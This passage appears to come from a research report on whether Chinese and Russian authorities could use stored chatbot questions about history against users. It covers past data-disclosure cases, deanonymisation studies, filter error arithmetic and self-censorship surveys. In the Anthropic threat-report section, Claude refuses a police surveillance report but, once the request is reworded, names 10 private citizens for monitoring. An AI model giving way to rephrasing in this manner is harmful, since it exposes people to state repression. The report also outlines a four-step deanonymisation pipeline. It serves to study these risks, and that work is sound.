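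Anthropic also changed its privacy policy, which since 8 July 2026 has allowed it to share chats from personal Claude accounts with the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. DeepSeek's policy uses the same phrase, but the consequences for a person who asks about 1989 are likely to be very different, because the United States has no memory laws.

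### Why silence is poor evidence

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's policies contain no figures on how often the companies disclose data to the authorities. ByteDance's TikTok publishes figures on government requests by country, but it does not operate in mainland China, and the figures do not cover Doubao.

In Russia, Yandex began publishing counts of government requests in 2020. Even an accurate count can omit most government access to user data, because the SORM equipment on a registered service lets the FSB take data without asking the company. A low count from Yandex or Sber would therefore not rule out constant surveillance.

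The lack of figures is also not evidence that Chinese police read chatbot logs every day. They have other ways to find out what people think, including seized phones and messaging apps, which show what a suspect told other people. Memory laws punish what people tell others, so a question typed to a chatbot is usually less useful to a prosecutor. But if an officer did read one and settled the matter with a warning, the user might never learn where the information came from, and there would be no court case for anyone else to find.

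## Cases in which states used messages, searches or chats against people

There is no well-known case of a state punishing someone for a private chatbot prompt about history, but states have used records of emails, video meetings and web searches against people. Two of the best-documented cases concern the memory of Tiananmen. Court papers and company statements show what officials asked for and what happened to the people involved.

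### Yahoo and an email about the anniversary

In April 2004 Shi Tao was an editor at a newspaper in Changsha, in central China. At a staff meeting he heard a summary of a top-secret notice telling the Chinese media how to behave before the 15th anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. He took notes, although a superior told him not to. Late on 20 April he emailed them from a Yahoo account to the editor of a dissident website in New York, who published them under the alias Shi had suggested, "198964".

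Before the end of the month, the Beijing State Security Bureau had sent a written demand to Yahoo's office in the city. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that works on behalf of Chinese prisoners, describes the demand in *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) and believes it is authentic. The bureau gave an email address and asked for the account's registration details, its login times and internet addresses, and the content of its emails over two months. DeepSeek and Moonshot hold much the same kinds of data about their users.

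Yahoo supplied information that tied the internet address used at 11:32 that night to the newspaper's office. The Changsha Intermediate People's Court's *Criminal Verdict* (2005) lists this information as the fourth of twelve items of evidence. The court also had the email itself, a notebook that Shi's wife had handed over, testimony from colleagues and a full confession, so it could probably have convicted him without Yahoo. Yahoo's data was probably more useful earlier, when it could lead investigators from an anonymous alias to a particular office. Officers detained Shi in November 2004, and the following April the court sentenced him to ten years for illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities. He left prison in August 2013, according to Amnesty International USA's *Imprisoned for Peaceful Expression*.

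Yahoo's chief lawyer told Congress in 2006 that the company had had "no information about the nature of the investigation". The demand, which surfaced a year later, named the suspected crime but did not name Shi or explain what he had done. However, the Dui Hua Foundation points out that China has often used state secrets charges to punish dissent, and that police had already obtained Yahoo user data on three other dissidents.

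The trial was closed. Yahoo's role attracted attention in September 2005, when Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, pointed to the passage in the verdict, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. If the judges had left it out, Yahoo's role might have stayed secret for much longer.

### Zoom and the 2020 commemorations

In May and June 2020, dissidents in the United States used Zoom to hold online commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. That December, American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, in connection with these meetings. Jin worked for Zoom in China, where he dealt with requests from the Chinese police and intelligence services.

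The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* describes the charges. Prosecutors allege that Jin gave Chinese officials the names, email addresses and internet addresses of some users outside China, and that he and others shut down at least four of the commemorations. His associates allegedly opened accounts in dissidents' names and fabricated evidence that the participants supported terrorism or shared child pornography, so that American managers would close the meetings.

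Some of the alleged consequences affected people in China. The authorities there briefly detained at least one person who had planned to speak at a commemoration. They also visited another participant's family and told them to make their relative stop criticising the government.

In 2023 prosecutors added nine defendants, including six police officers and two officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that questioned DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee*, Jin took orders directly from these officials. They allegedly tried from 2018 to silence one dissident in New York, whose meetings Jin moved to a slow server before blocking the accounts. All ten defendants were at large when the department announced the charges, so no court had tested the evidence.

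Zoom confirmed part of the story in *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020), saying it had dismissed the employee for breaking its rules, including by trying to get round internal limits on access. Its investigation had found that he shared some users' data with the Chinese authorities, or had others share it. Zoom believed at that stage that fewer than ten of those users were outside China, and said he might also have passed on information about a Tiananmen meeting. Zoom's *Transparency Report* confirms that Chinese officials sent requests in the days before the commemorations and that Zoom ended some meetings as a result.

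China blocked Zoom without warning in September 2019, which gave it considerable leverage over the company. To get the service restored, Zoom's executives offered a "rectification plan" that included checking Chinese users' identities, storing their data in China and appointing a contact for the police. According to court documents reported by CyberScoop, an American news site, the plan also included monitoring users' communications for discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom says it never carried out a proposal to work with a Chinese partner on technology to analyse what people said in meetings hosted in China. China unblocked the service that November.

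Zoom, an American company with American servers, could have given up the Chinese market. DeepSeek and Moonshot can't leave China as easily, so they would have less power to refuse a similar demand.

Officials can sometimes obtain conversations without the company's help. In a separate complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Yuanjun Tang, a dissident in New York, recorded a Tiananmen commemoration on Zoom in June 2020 while working for China's Ministry of State Security. Even perfect encryption does not stop a participant from recording a call. A private exchange with a chatbot has no other participants who could inform on the user, so in that respect it is safer than a meeting.

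### WeChat's analysis of files sent abroad

WeChat, the messaging app of the Chinese company Tencent, censors political content for accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number but not for accounts registered abroad. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated whether WeChat nevertheless examined what foreign accounts sent one another.

Surveillance alone has no effect that users can see, so the researchers looked for a visible effect on Chinese accounts. When WeChat judges a file to be sensitive, it stores the file's hash, a short string of characters that identifies its contents, and then blocks any file with the same hash. At the time, the analysis took too long for WeChat to block a sensitive document the first time anyone sent it.

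Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) describes how researchers used that delay in a test in late 2019. They created three new documents containing the name of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and sent them first to a group containing only accounts with Canadian phone numbers, then to a group that included a Chinese account. WeChat blocked all three immediately in the second group. When the researchers sent more than 100 similar documents straight to a Chinese account, WeChat let every one through the first time. It must therefore have analysed the three documents when they were sent to the Canadian group.

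The researchers repeated the test with copies of a cartoon mourning Liu Xiaobo. WeChat blocked all 60 copies that had first passed through the Canadian group, and 49 of the 60 that had not. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) describes another experiment, in which the researchers made pairs of images with the same hash, one political and one harmless. After they sent the political image between foreign accounts, WeChat blocked the harmless one when they sent it between Chinese accounts, which it would have had no other reason to do.

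Citizen Lab did not find that an official had asked for this analysis or received its results. It also did not test whether WeChat analysed the text of chats. Tencent replied that content shared among its international users was private, according to Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020). Nobody is known to have suffered because of a file in the experiments.

The case is still relevant to chatbots because a Chinese company used foreigners' private messages to improve censorship in China. A chatbot provider could do the same with questions. If users in Toronto typed a new code word for 4 June into a Chinese chatbot, the company could add it to the keyword list it uses in Shanghai. There is no evidence that any provider has done so.

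Citizen Lab's researchers also requested the personal data Tencent held on them and asked its data protection staff detailed questions. Neither the request nor the questions revealed the analysis the researchers had just measured.

### Russia's first fines for searching

Shi and the people at the Zoom meetings were communicating with others, but Russia's Article 13.53 allows a fine for a search even if no one else was involved. The first cases under it are therefore the closest precedents for a private prompt to a chatbot.

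The first person fined was Sergei Glukhikh, a 20-year-old nurse from Kamensk-Uralsky in the Urals. On the bus to work on the morning of 24 September 2025, he searched Google for the Azov brigade, a Ukrainian unit that Russia has declared a terrorist organisation. While he was still on the bus, strangers phoned him and suggested meeting at his hospital to discuss alternative civilian service. OVD-Info (2025), citing his lawyer, reports that they then drove him to the FSB, which held him for two hours and copied the contents of his phone.

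A judge sent the first version of the case back to the police in November. In the revised version, the police specified that Google's image results had shown Glukhikh the brigade's badge, which is on the federal list of extremist materials. On 10 December the court fined him 3,000 roubles (less than 40 dollars). By then he had left his job at the hospital, where, according to his lawyer, people had hounded him.

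How the FSB learned of the search is still disputed. Some Russian media and Glukhikh's lawyer suspected his mobile operator, T2, which denied handing over a customer's search history. Meduza's *Russian officials are prosecuting their first case over an 'illegal Internet search'* points out that T2 could not have read the search, because Google encrypts the connection. T2 might still have given the police metadata confirming that he used a search engine at that time.

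A police officer told the judge that an FSB officer sitting next to Glukhikh on the bus had noticed what he was doing, according to The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling 'Extremist' Content* (2025). Mikhail Akhmetyev of the SOVA Center, a Russian group that monitors the use of extremism laws, gave Caucasian Knot a different explanation in *Analysts have assessed two cases of Chechen residents being prosecuted* (2026). He thought the FSB was already investigating Glukhikh for another reason and found the searches in the phone's browser history.

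Akhmetyev's explanation seems the most likely. An FSB officer confirmed in court that Glukhikh had already come to the agency's attention, and the case file contained photographs of his search history. The phone call about civilian service also looks more like a prepared pretext than a reaction to a search made minutes earlier. But Glukhikh's lawyer said that screenshots of the searches that circulated on Telegram were fake, and the FSB officer told the court that "the forms and methods we use are not disclosed."

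Other cases followed slowly. Caucasian Knot counted five by June 2026. The table shows the four with the most detail.

| Case | What the person looked for | How the authorities found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergei Glukhikh, Urals, September 2025 | The Azov brigade | Disputed; probably from his phone | Fine of 3,000 roubles |
| Isa Magamadov, Chechnya, early 2026 | Two Telegram channels, one run by a banned Chechen movement | Not disclosed | Found guilty; fine not disclosed |
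| A 19-year-old in Kurgan, August 2026 | A song on the federal list, played through a VPN | An unspecified operation by the anti-extremism police | Charged; court yet to rule |
| A man born in 2002, Chechnya, December 2026 | A banned movement's Telegram channel | The anti-extremism and local police; method not disclosed | Fine of 3,000 roubles |

The police in the Kurgan case did not name the song, according to *Ищете запрещенную музыку через VPN?* (Antipov, 2026). A VPN hides the sites a person visits from the internet provider, but it doesn't remove anything from the phone. RIA Novosti also reported a fine in the Moscow region in November. The Agency of Political News, a Russian site, reported that a court in the Kemerovo region fined the parents of a 16-year-old over a search.

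Fifteen months after the law took effect, probably fewer than a dozen cases are publicly known, and none is known to involve a question about history. Alexander Verkhovsky, who heads the SOVA Center, called the penalties isolated and thought it too early to analyse how the law was being enforced. He also expected the police to prove intent easily, since they could use a person's browser history.

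The article applies only if the user knew the material was extremist, and a chatbot log could show this better than a list of searches. RIA Novosti's *Жителя Чечни оштрафовали за поиск экстремистского Telegram-канала* (2026) reports that in the most recent Chechen case, the court's press office said the man had known the movement was banned and had opened its channel out of curiosity. If a student in Moscow asks a chatbot for Lemkin's essay on the Ukrainian famine, the chatbot warns that Russia has banned it, and the student asks for it anyway, the log contains both the search and evidence that the student knew of the ban.

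### Cases that did involve a chatbot

In the known cases closest to punishment for a prompt, the user had published something. In 2023, police in the Chinese province of Gansu detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write a false report of a deadly train crash and posted it online. The public post led police to him, and they did not need OpenAI's records to find it.

A Russian case from 2026 was less serious and had nothing to do with politics. A woman in a village in the Amur region used ChatGPT to add a bear to a photograph of her street and sent the picture to a neighbour as a joke. It spread on social media, and the authorities called out hunters to look for the bear. According to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, the woman provided the evidence herself by phoning the police and confessing, and in October a judge fined her 15,000 roubles for spreading false information.

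Vadim Bagaturia, a Russian lawyer, warned in September 2026 that people who post their conversations with chatbots could face criminal charges for the chatbot's words, RuNews24 reported. His warning did not cover questions asked in private.

In July 2025, Turkish prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation after Grok's replies to users on the social network X included insults to President Erdoğan and Atatürk. A court blocked access to about 50 posts. The exchanges were public, so the authorities could read both the questions and the answers without asking xAI for logs.

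*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025), from the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, says that prompts could be used against dissidents. The foundation advises people who fear state surveillance to assume that a company can collect anything they type and link it to them. The advice is sensible for dissidents, but the newsletter does not name anyone whom a state has punished for a prompt.

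### Why a case could stay hidden

Investigators can use a log to find a suspect and then build the case on other evidence. If Shi Tao's verdict had left out the passage on Yahoo, the case would have appeared to rest on a notebook, witnesses and a confession. A court record could omit a chatbot log in the same way. Chinese courts have also published far fewer judgments since 2021, and political cases are among those they are least likely to publish.

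Even an open trial may not reveal how the state got its information. Glukhikh had a lawyer, reporters covered his case, and an FSB officer appeared in court, yet the public does not know for certain how the FSB found out about his Google search. If officers had found a chatbot conversation on his phone instead, the court papers might have described it only as material from the device.

For these reasons, the lack of known cases does not prove that nothing has happened, but the reasons are not evidence of hidden cases. It is quite possible that no state has yet considered private questions to a chatbot worth pursuing.

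### How far the comparison goes

A chatbot log can reveal more about what a person thinks than the records in these cases did. Yahoo's data linked an email to an office, and Glukhikh's search history consisted of a few names.

Most prosecutions depend more on what the user did with those thoughts. Shi went to prison for sending a secret document abroad for publication. Prosecutors said the Chinese officials in the Zoom case wanted to stop public commemorations. If Shi had only asked a chatbot how newspapers should cover the anniversary, he would not have committed a comparable offence, though the question could have drawn attention to him.

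The Russian fines are the exception, because the state punished people for looking something up. But the law covers a defined class of banned material, and the penalty for a single offence is small. The fines are evidence that if a state makes it illegal to seek out certain texts, its police may eventually charge someone who used a chatbot to find one. They are weaker evidence that police will search chat logs for unwelcome opinions about the past.

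### Users outside China and Russia

Someone in Lyon with no ties to China probably runs very little risk by asking DeepSeek about Tiananmen. Chinese police can't arrest anyone in France, and officials have little to gain from identifying a foreign pupil writing an essay. The Zoom case supports this view. The company believed it had exposed the data of fewer than ten users outside China, and the officials' known targets were people organising or joining commemorations.

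The same case suggests a greater risk for people with family in China, because officers allegedly put pressure on a participant abroad by visiting relatives at home. They could do that without an extradition request or any power over the participant. A chat log would only need to contain a name and something officials objected to for them to use it this way.

Travel can also bring a user back within a state's reach. Luo Daiqing, a Chinese student at the University of Minnesota, posted tweets mocking China's leadership while he was in the United States. Police detained him after he went home to Wuhan for the summer, and in November 2019 a court sentenced him to six months in prison. His tweets were public, so his case shows the danger of returning home, not the use of private logs. Since July 2024, however, Chinese rules have set out how state security officers may inspect phones and other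 devices. An inspection could expose a traveller's questions to a chatbot if the chat history is still on the phone.

Some emigrants also remain on the Chinese version of a service. Citizen Lab found that a WeChat account first registered with a mainland number stayed under Chinese terms and censorship after its owner switched to a foreign number. If a student moves from Chengdu to Toronto and keeps using a chatbot account opened at home, the company may likewise still hold a phone number linked to a Chinese identity card. If the student asks about 1989 and mentions an aunt who still lives in Beijing, the police could use the log to identify both the student and a relative they could visit.

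## How readily stored conversations can be sorted and tied to persons

If a state searched stored chats for everyone who asked about June 1989, the value of the results would depend on how accurately software could pick those questions out of billions of others and on what the rest of the text revealed about the people who asked.

### Five possible uses

A state with access to stored conversations could try to identify individuals, watch a group such as exiles or students, measure opinion, improve its filters, or steer the answers people get. There is no public evidence that any state has done any of this with chatbot questions about history. The table grades each use by its closest known precedent.

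| Use | Grade | Nearest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Naming individuals | Documented for chatbot logs | American investigators gave OpenAI some prompts and demanded the records of whoever had typed them |
| Watching a group | Documented for other data | A China-based operator sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people in and around Uyghur units in Syria |
| Measuring opinion | Documented for other data | A probable contractor for the Chinese government scored news and social media posts by political sensitivity |
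| Improving filters | Documented for chatbot logs against misuse, and for other data in censorship | Anthropic built new detection tools from the chats of users it had banned; WeChat used foreign users' files to censor Chinese accounts |
| Steering answers | Only possible | ChatGPT adapts its answers to a user's past chats, but no state is known to have used such records to change what someone learns about history |

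Measuring opinion would be the easiest of these uses to hide, because it needs no names. A provider could give officials a monthly count of questions about 1989 for each city, though this would measure curiosity rather than belief. If the count jumped in one university town before the anniversary, officials would know where to send police.

### What ordinary chats give away

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined what can be inferred about users from chats stripped of explicit personal details. The researchers used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information. The researchers had Meta's Llama remove every message in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then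 guess each person's age group, gender and country from the rest.

They scored the guesses on a scale that combines how many of the people in each category the model found with how often its guesses were right, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The country score may overstate the model's ability. The paper's introduction describes removing the names of places and organisations, but its methods section treats that step as part of a separate count of disclosures. If place names stayed in the text, the model could easily have guessed the country of a user who had asked about traffic in Lagos.

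The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male and fluent English as a sign that the user was American, so it classified half of the women as men and assigned about half of the Pakistani users to the wrong country. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A police force using such a model to look for exiles would probably make similar mistakes. It might overlook a student from Chengdu who writes good English in Toronto and flag a Canadian who is learning Chinese.

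Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. Searches revealed more than chats about religion and income, but less about age, education and voting preference. Of these traits, voting preference is the closest to an opinion about the past. Only 38 of the 212 were women, so the comparison mainly describes men.

One conversation can be enough to identify a user if it is personal. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes a chat from which a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes. That was the most extreme case in the study, and people say more about themselves when they discuss their mental health than when they ask for a death toll. A user who mentions an aunt in Beijing while asking about history reveals more than the death toll question does, but less than the mental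 health chat.

### The profile a chatbot writes by itself

A provider may already have a summary of the user from its memory feature. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT saves, using the histories of 80 regular users, nearly all from Europe or the United States. The users had obtained their data under the European right of access and donated it for research.

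ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations where it saved anything, about one in eleven prompts (2,050 of 22,971) led it to save a memory. Users had asked it to remember something in only 4% of these cases. The researchers found those requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were worded differently.

About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from the specially protected categories, mostly about health. Only 2% of the protected entries, about three memories in the whole collection, contained political opinions. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and its labels matched those of human readers only 73% of the time, so a count that small is very rough. Still, ChatGPT does not seem to have been compiling lists of its users' political views.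 OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains the model not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

Anyone who holds the log can ignore that restriction. Dash and colleagues taught three open-weight models to write memories the way ChatGPT does, and the models' entries were about 60% similar in meaning to the real ones. The researchers concluded that running such a model on every prompt would reveal more sensitive information than ChatGPT had saved. A state that obtained the chats could therefore profile users itself, even if the service never had.

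*What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces parts of one such profile. The programmer Simon Willison had found a prompt that made ChatGPT print its summary of him. The summary stated where he lived, the months in which he had mentioned living there, what he cooked and which birds he liked. It also listed his device, the age of his account and the share of his recent messages on each topic. Readers later reported that ChatGPT had begun refusing the prompt. Refusing hides the summary from users but doesn't delete it.

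A similar summary of a teacher's chats might read "lives in Perm, teaches history, often asks about the Nazi-Soviet pact." An officer could read that in a few seconds without opening the chats.

### Matching a text to a name

The phone number on a Kimi account usually identifies the user. Guessing who wrote a chat matters more for copies that have lost their link to an account, such as chats kept for human reviewers, transcripts sold by resellers, or requests that one company has forwarded to another.

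Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how often AI can identify who wrote such text. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the author. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%), named the wrong one in 25, and gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers point out that these people were easier to find than most because they had not been trying to hide.

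The same team also tested the agent on text much closer to a chatbot log, using partly redacted transcripts that Anthropic had published of an AI's interviews with 125 scientists. The agent tried 33 of these, apparently identified nine people correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. The scientists had been describing their own research, which the agent could look up in published papers. Most people who ask about a famine have no comparable public record.

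For larger numbers of people, the researchers used four steps:

1. A model extracts telling details from each text, such as jobs, places, interests and habits of writing.
2. A search program compares these details with a large set of known profiles and keeps the most similar ones.
3. A stronger model reads the shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
4. The system gives the match a confidence score and names someone only if the score is high enough.

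The third step made the greatest difference. The system searched about 89,000 candidates for the forum accounts of 987 people, with the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right. It found 4.4% of the accounts with the similarity search alone and 45.1% with the stronger model.

The models make such investigations cheaper, but Lermen and colleagues do not claim that the models find things a skilled investigator would miss. A security service could always afford to have someone read everything that one prominent dissident wrote, and it can now do something similar for thousands of obscure people. The researchers list surveillance of dissidents among the likely government uses, but their experiments involved no government.

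### What state-linked operators have sorted so far

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which accused Chinese companies of forwarding their customers' chats, also has a chapter on surveillance. It describes people working for or with states who used Claude between January and July 2026 to sort information about dissidents, minorities and ordinary citizens. The information came from social media posts, group chats, news articles, phone records and government databases. Anthropic reports no case of these people sorting others' chatbot conversations.

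| Operator, as Anthropic judged it | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese municipal police and state security | Social media, civil society websites, a government surveillance database | Daily reports; 10 private citizens named for "control"; details of protest sites abroad |
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiles of possible informants in Syria, and attempts to recruit them |
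| China-based religious affairs unit | Chinese and foreign social media and other sources in several languages | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures |
| Probable contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | 15 to 30 or more news articles a day, with social media | Briefings that scored items by political sensitivity |
| Two Iranian domestic security units | 155,216 tweets; identities collected through a disguised browser extension | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts singled out |
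| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Calls, texts and call records from a network of about 25 million SIM cards | A working platform that Anthropic's ban did not stop |
| S2T, a commercial surveillance company, or someone acting for it | Social media posts, about 25 at a time | A pilot that labelled authors by location and political leaning |

The first of these cases comes closest to questions about history, because the targets included people who organise Tiananmen commemorations. One state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a related case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on people the police considered a threat to stability. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named 10 private citizens and suggested what to do about them, including closely monitoring their movements.

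The Iranian units fed their findings into a shared system called Arman. Each person's file had space for a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". Such a file could easily hold chatbot questions too, though Anthropic does not mention any. In Mali, the platform wrote a dossier on any phone number that an officer entered, without checking for court approval. Closing the consultant's Claude account ended the design work but did not stop the surveillance, because the platform ran on models installed on the agency's own machines.

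The chatbot logs used in all these cases were the operators' own. Anthropic used their prompts and account data to work out who they probably were. One had disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic banned the accounts and used the chats to improve its detection tools. This search by an American company for people who were spying on others is the best-documented political sorting of chatbot logs.

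OpenAI has described similar cases. Its February 2025 threat report described probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for collecting posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the results went to Chinese embassies and intelligence officers, which OpenAI could not confirm. Its October 2025 report described a user who wanted help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records, but OpenAI did not show that anyone had built it. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* describes a third case, in which a Chinese official's requests to ChatGPT exposed a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. NTD, a broadcaster founded by Falun Gong practitioners, is strongly hostile to the Communist Party, but its account of the campaign comes from OpenAI.

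Three Citizen Lab researchers, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), discussed Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, published in the online journal Just Security in October. Their article is about governments that threaten or silence their critics in other countries. They see four changes, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net. AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that such work used to need. It can assemble scattered public information into a file on one person. A few employees can supervise reports written largely by AI, and the results can help with physical surveillance, coercion or the recruitment of informants.

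The three researchers acknowledge that their evidence covers what one company noticed over a few months, that some of the attributions are weak, and that nothing in it shows that the online research led to a physical attack. They also recommend that AI companies stop relying on obvious keywords to catch such users and look instead for a combination of social media monitoring, locating people, looking for their weaknesses and guessing their politics. The same method would help a censor, because several weak signs in a user's history can reveal more than a single forbidden word does.

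A tool that labels people by location and political leaning from their posts would need little change to do the same from their chatbot conversations, though a private question is usually less useful to a prosecutor than a public post.

### How many innocent people a filter would flag

Suppose a service has 50 million users, and 50,000 of them, or one in a thousand, ask a forbidden question about history. Suppose also that a filter correctly flags 95% of these people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but most engineers would consider such a filter very good.

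The filter flags 47,500 of the people who asked the question. It also flags 0.5% of the 49.95 million who didn't, or 249,750 people. Of the about 297,000 users flagged, only 16% asked the question.

If *p* is the share of users who ask, *t* the share of askers whom the filter catches and *f* the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can make most flags wrong. Lermen and colleagues use nearly the same formula for matching accounts, with an extra term for cases where the right person is among the candidates but the system picks someone else.

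Now suppose that every asker asks twice, the filter checks two prompts from every other user, and a user is identified as an asker only if both prompts are flagged. If the errors are independent, the filter correctly identifies an asker with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 and wrongly identifies another user with a probability of 0.005 × 0.005.

| | One flag needed | Two flags needed |
|---|---|---|
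| Askers flagged | 47,500 | 45,125 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 249,750 | About 1,250 |
| All flagged users | About 297,000 | About 46,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 97% |
| Askers missed | 2,500 | 4,875 |

An official who questioned everyone with a single flag would be wrong about five people in six. Under the second rule, far fewer people are wrongly flagged, but each of them is worse off because the official has good reason to trust the flag, and a denial will sound like a lie. The user may never have seen the flag and so can't explain what caused it.

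In practice, a filter's errors are rarely independent. The Communist Party celebrates the students who protested at Tiananmen on 4 May 1919 against the treatment of China at the Paris peace conference. A filter could easily mistake a pupil's question about that day for one about 1989. If the pupil is writing an essay, the filter will probably make the same mistake with the next question. If a fifth of the people wrongly flagged once are wrongly flagged again, the two-flag rule still wrongly flags about 50,000 people, and fewer than half of all its flags are right.

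How much the errors matter depends on how the records are used. Someone measuring opinion can estimate the error rate and correct for it. A police force deciding whom to watch may accept many mistakes, since they mostly harm the people it watches. It can also act on only the strongest matches. In one test by Lermen and colleagues, only one person in 10,000 had a true match. Their system could still find about 9% of those people, with nine in ten of the matches it gave being correct, because it gave no answer when its confidence was low.

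Long retention makes this kind of sorting more accurate, partly because longer logs capture repeated questions. If someone asks about 1989 every June, a 30-day log will hold at most one of those questions, while a five-year log will hold five. Older chats also supply context, such as showing that a pupil asked the questions for an essay, and details that help match accounts to people. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link people's comments across different film forums on Reddit, they matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

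However, Zaman and Garimella found that most of what revealed a user's country and gender in the ChatGPT histories was already in the first 5% of their messages. Other information builds up slowly, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that repeated chats reveal more and more about a person. A short log may therefore be enough to guess that a user is a man in Nigeria, but not enough to identify him.

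More text also gives the filter more chances to be wrong. If it checks 100 prompts from each user, with the same 0.5% chance of error on each and errors independent of one another, about 9% of innocent users, or roughly 4.5 million people, will collect at least two flags. A provider with a long archive would have to compare the number of flags with the number of prompts or, if it still has the text, have a stronger model reread the flagged chats in full.

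## Surveys and studies of whether people censor their own questions

Chat logs contain only the questions that people were willing to type. Some users who suspect that the state may be watching will ask fewer questions or blander ones, which researchers call a chilling effect. They have measured it for web searches and encyclopaedia articles, with disputed results. Researchers studying chatbots have mostly examined what users believe about privacy and what they do to protect it.

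### What chatbot users believe and do

Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, studied 41 people, mostly computer science students and staff at a London university. According to the abstract, 76% of them did not understand basic privacy risks. That figure does not appear in the results, which suggest greater awareness. When the researchers listed three risks (revealing one's identity, being recognised by one's writing style and being profiled by personality), 71% of participants knew of at least two. The 76% may be everyone except the 24% who took more than one step to protect themselves when using chatbots, in which case it measures behaviour rather than knowledge.

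The participants had little to fear, because they chatted about pets, graduations and morning routines, and the researchers had promised to keep the conversations on their own machines. When asked about their usual habits, about three in ten said they took no precautions with chatbots. Three people said they concealed who they were, for example by changing personal details or avoiding subjects such as beliefs and ideology. Avoiding those subjects is the closest the study comes to an example of someone avoiding a question about history.

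*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study in which ten computer science students in the United States used a copy of ChatGPT without knowing that the study was about privacy. Their tasks included drafting emails and summarising text that contained personal details. In the first session, they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for these details. In the second, a panel appeared before each risky message was sent and offered to remove, blur or replace the sensitive parts, and the students protected more of the details. The panel detected names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. A question about the death toll in Beijing contains none of these, so it would not trigger this kind of warning.

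In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated it more sensitive than emails, religious views or political views. Many still discussed their health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT. The lower rating for political views suggests that few respondents had a hostile government in mind.

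Women in the United States who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health are a closer parallel, because some of them fear prosecution. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants worried about surveillance and criminal charges but still typed in detailed personal information. They wanted answers that fitted their own situation, and the chatbots' follow-up questions drew out more. Fear evidently does not always stop people from asking when they badly need an answer. A question about 1939 is seldom urgent, though, so it is probably much easier to drop.

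A chatbot can also seem safer to talk to than a person. Some of the LGBTQ+ people in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) hid their identity from chatbots because they distrusted the companies with their data, while others found a chatbot more private than a person. A student in Chengdu might likewise rather ask a chatbot about 1989 than ask a classmate who could report the conversation, even though the chatbot service keeps a searchable copy of the question.

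People also share more when a chatbot seems to understand them, as almost all participants reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026). Most did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few typed instead of speaking because they thought they gave away more by voice.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

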